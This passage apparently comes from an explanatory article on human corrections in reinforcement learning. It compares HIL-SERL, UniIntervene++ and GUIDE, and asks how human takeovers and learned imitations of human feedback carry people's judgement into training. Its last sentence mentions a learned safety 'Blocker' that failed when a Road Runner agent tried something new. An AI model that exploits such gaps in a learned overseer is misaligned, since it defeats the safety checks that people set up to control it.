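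HIL-SERL did not learn directly from the timing of takeovers either, but its corrections came from a person who could respond to anything in the scene. With UniIntervene++, most corrections come from a path and a routine that people chose in advance, so they reflect only the human preferences that someone thought to include.

Going by the averages, only about one in 73 assisted steps in UniIntervene++ was under human control. These steps could be the best evidence of what people find unacceptable, since people took over mainly for safety. Yet the program stores them the same way as software corrections and does not penalize the action that prompted the override. The agent can learn from the human's correction, but it gets no separate signal that a person objected.

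Software could instead learn to imitate a particular person's judgement. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people gave agents continuous feedback as the agents acted. A second network learned to reproduce each person's feedback, so training could continue without them. After ten minutes of human feedback, success rates were up to 30% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Such a network keeps more of the person's judgement than a fixed path does, but it can be wrong in situations the person never rated, much as the Blocker failed when the *Road Runner* agent tried something new.
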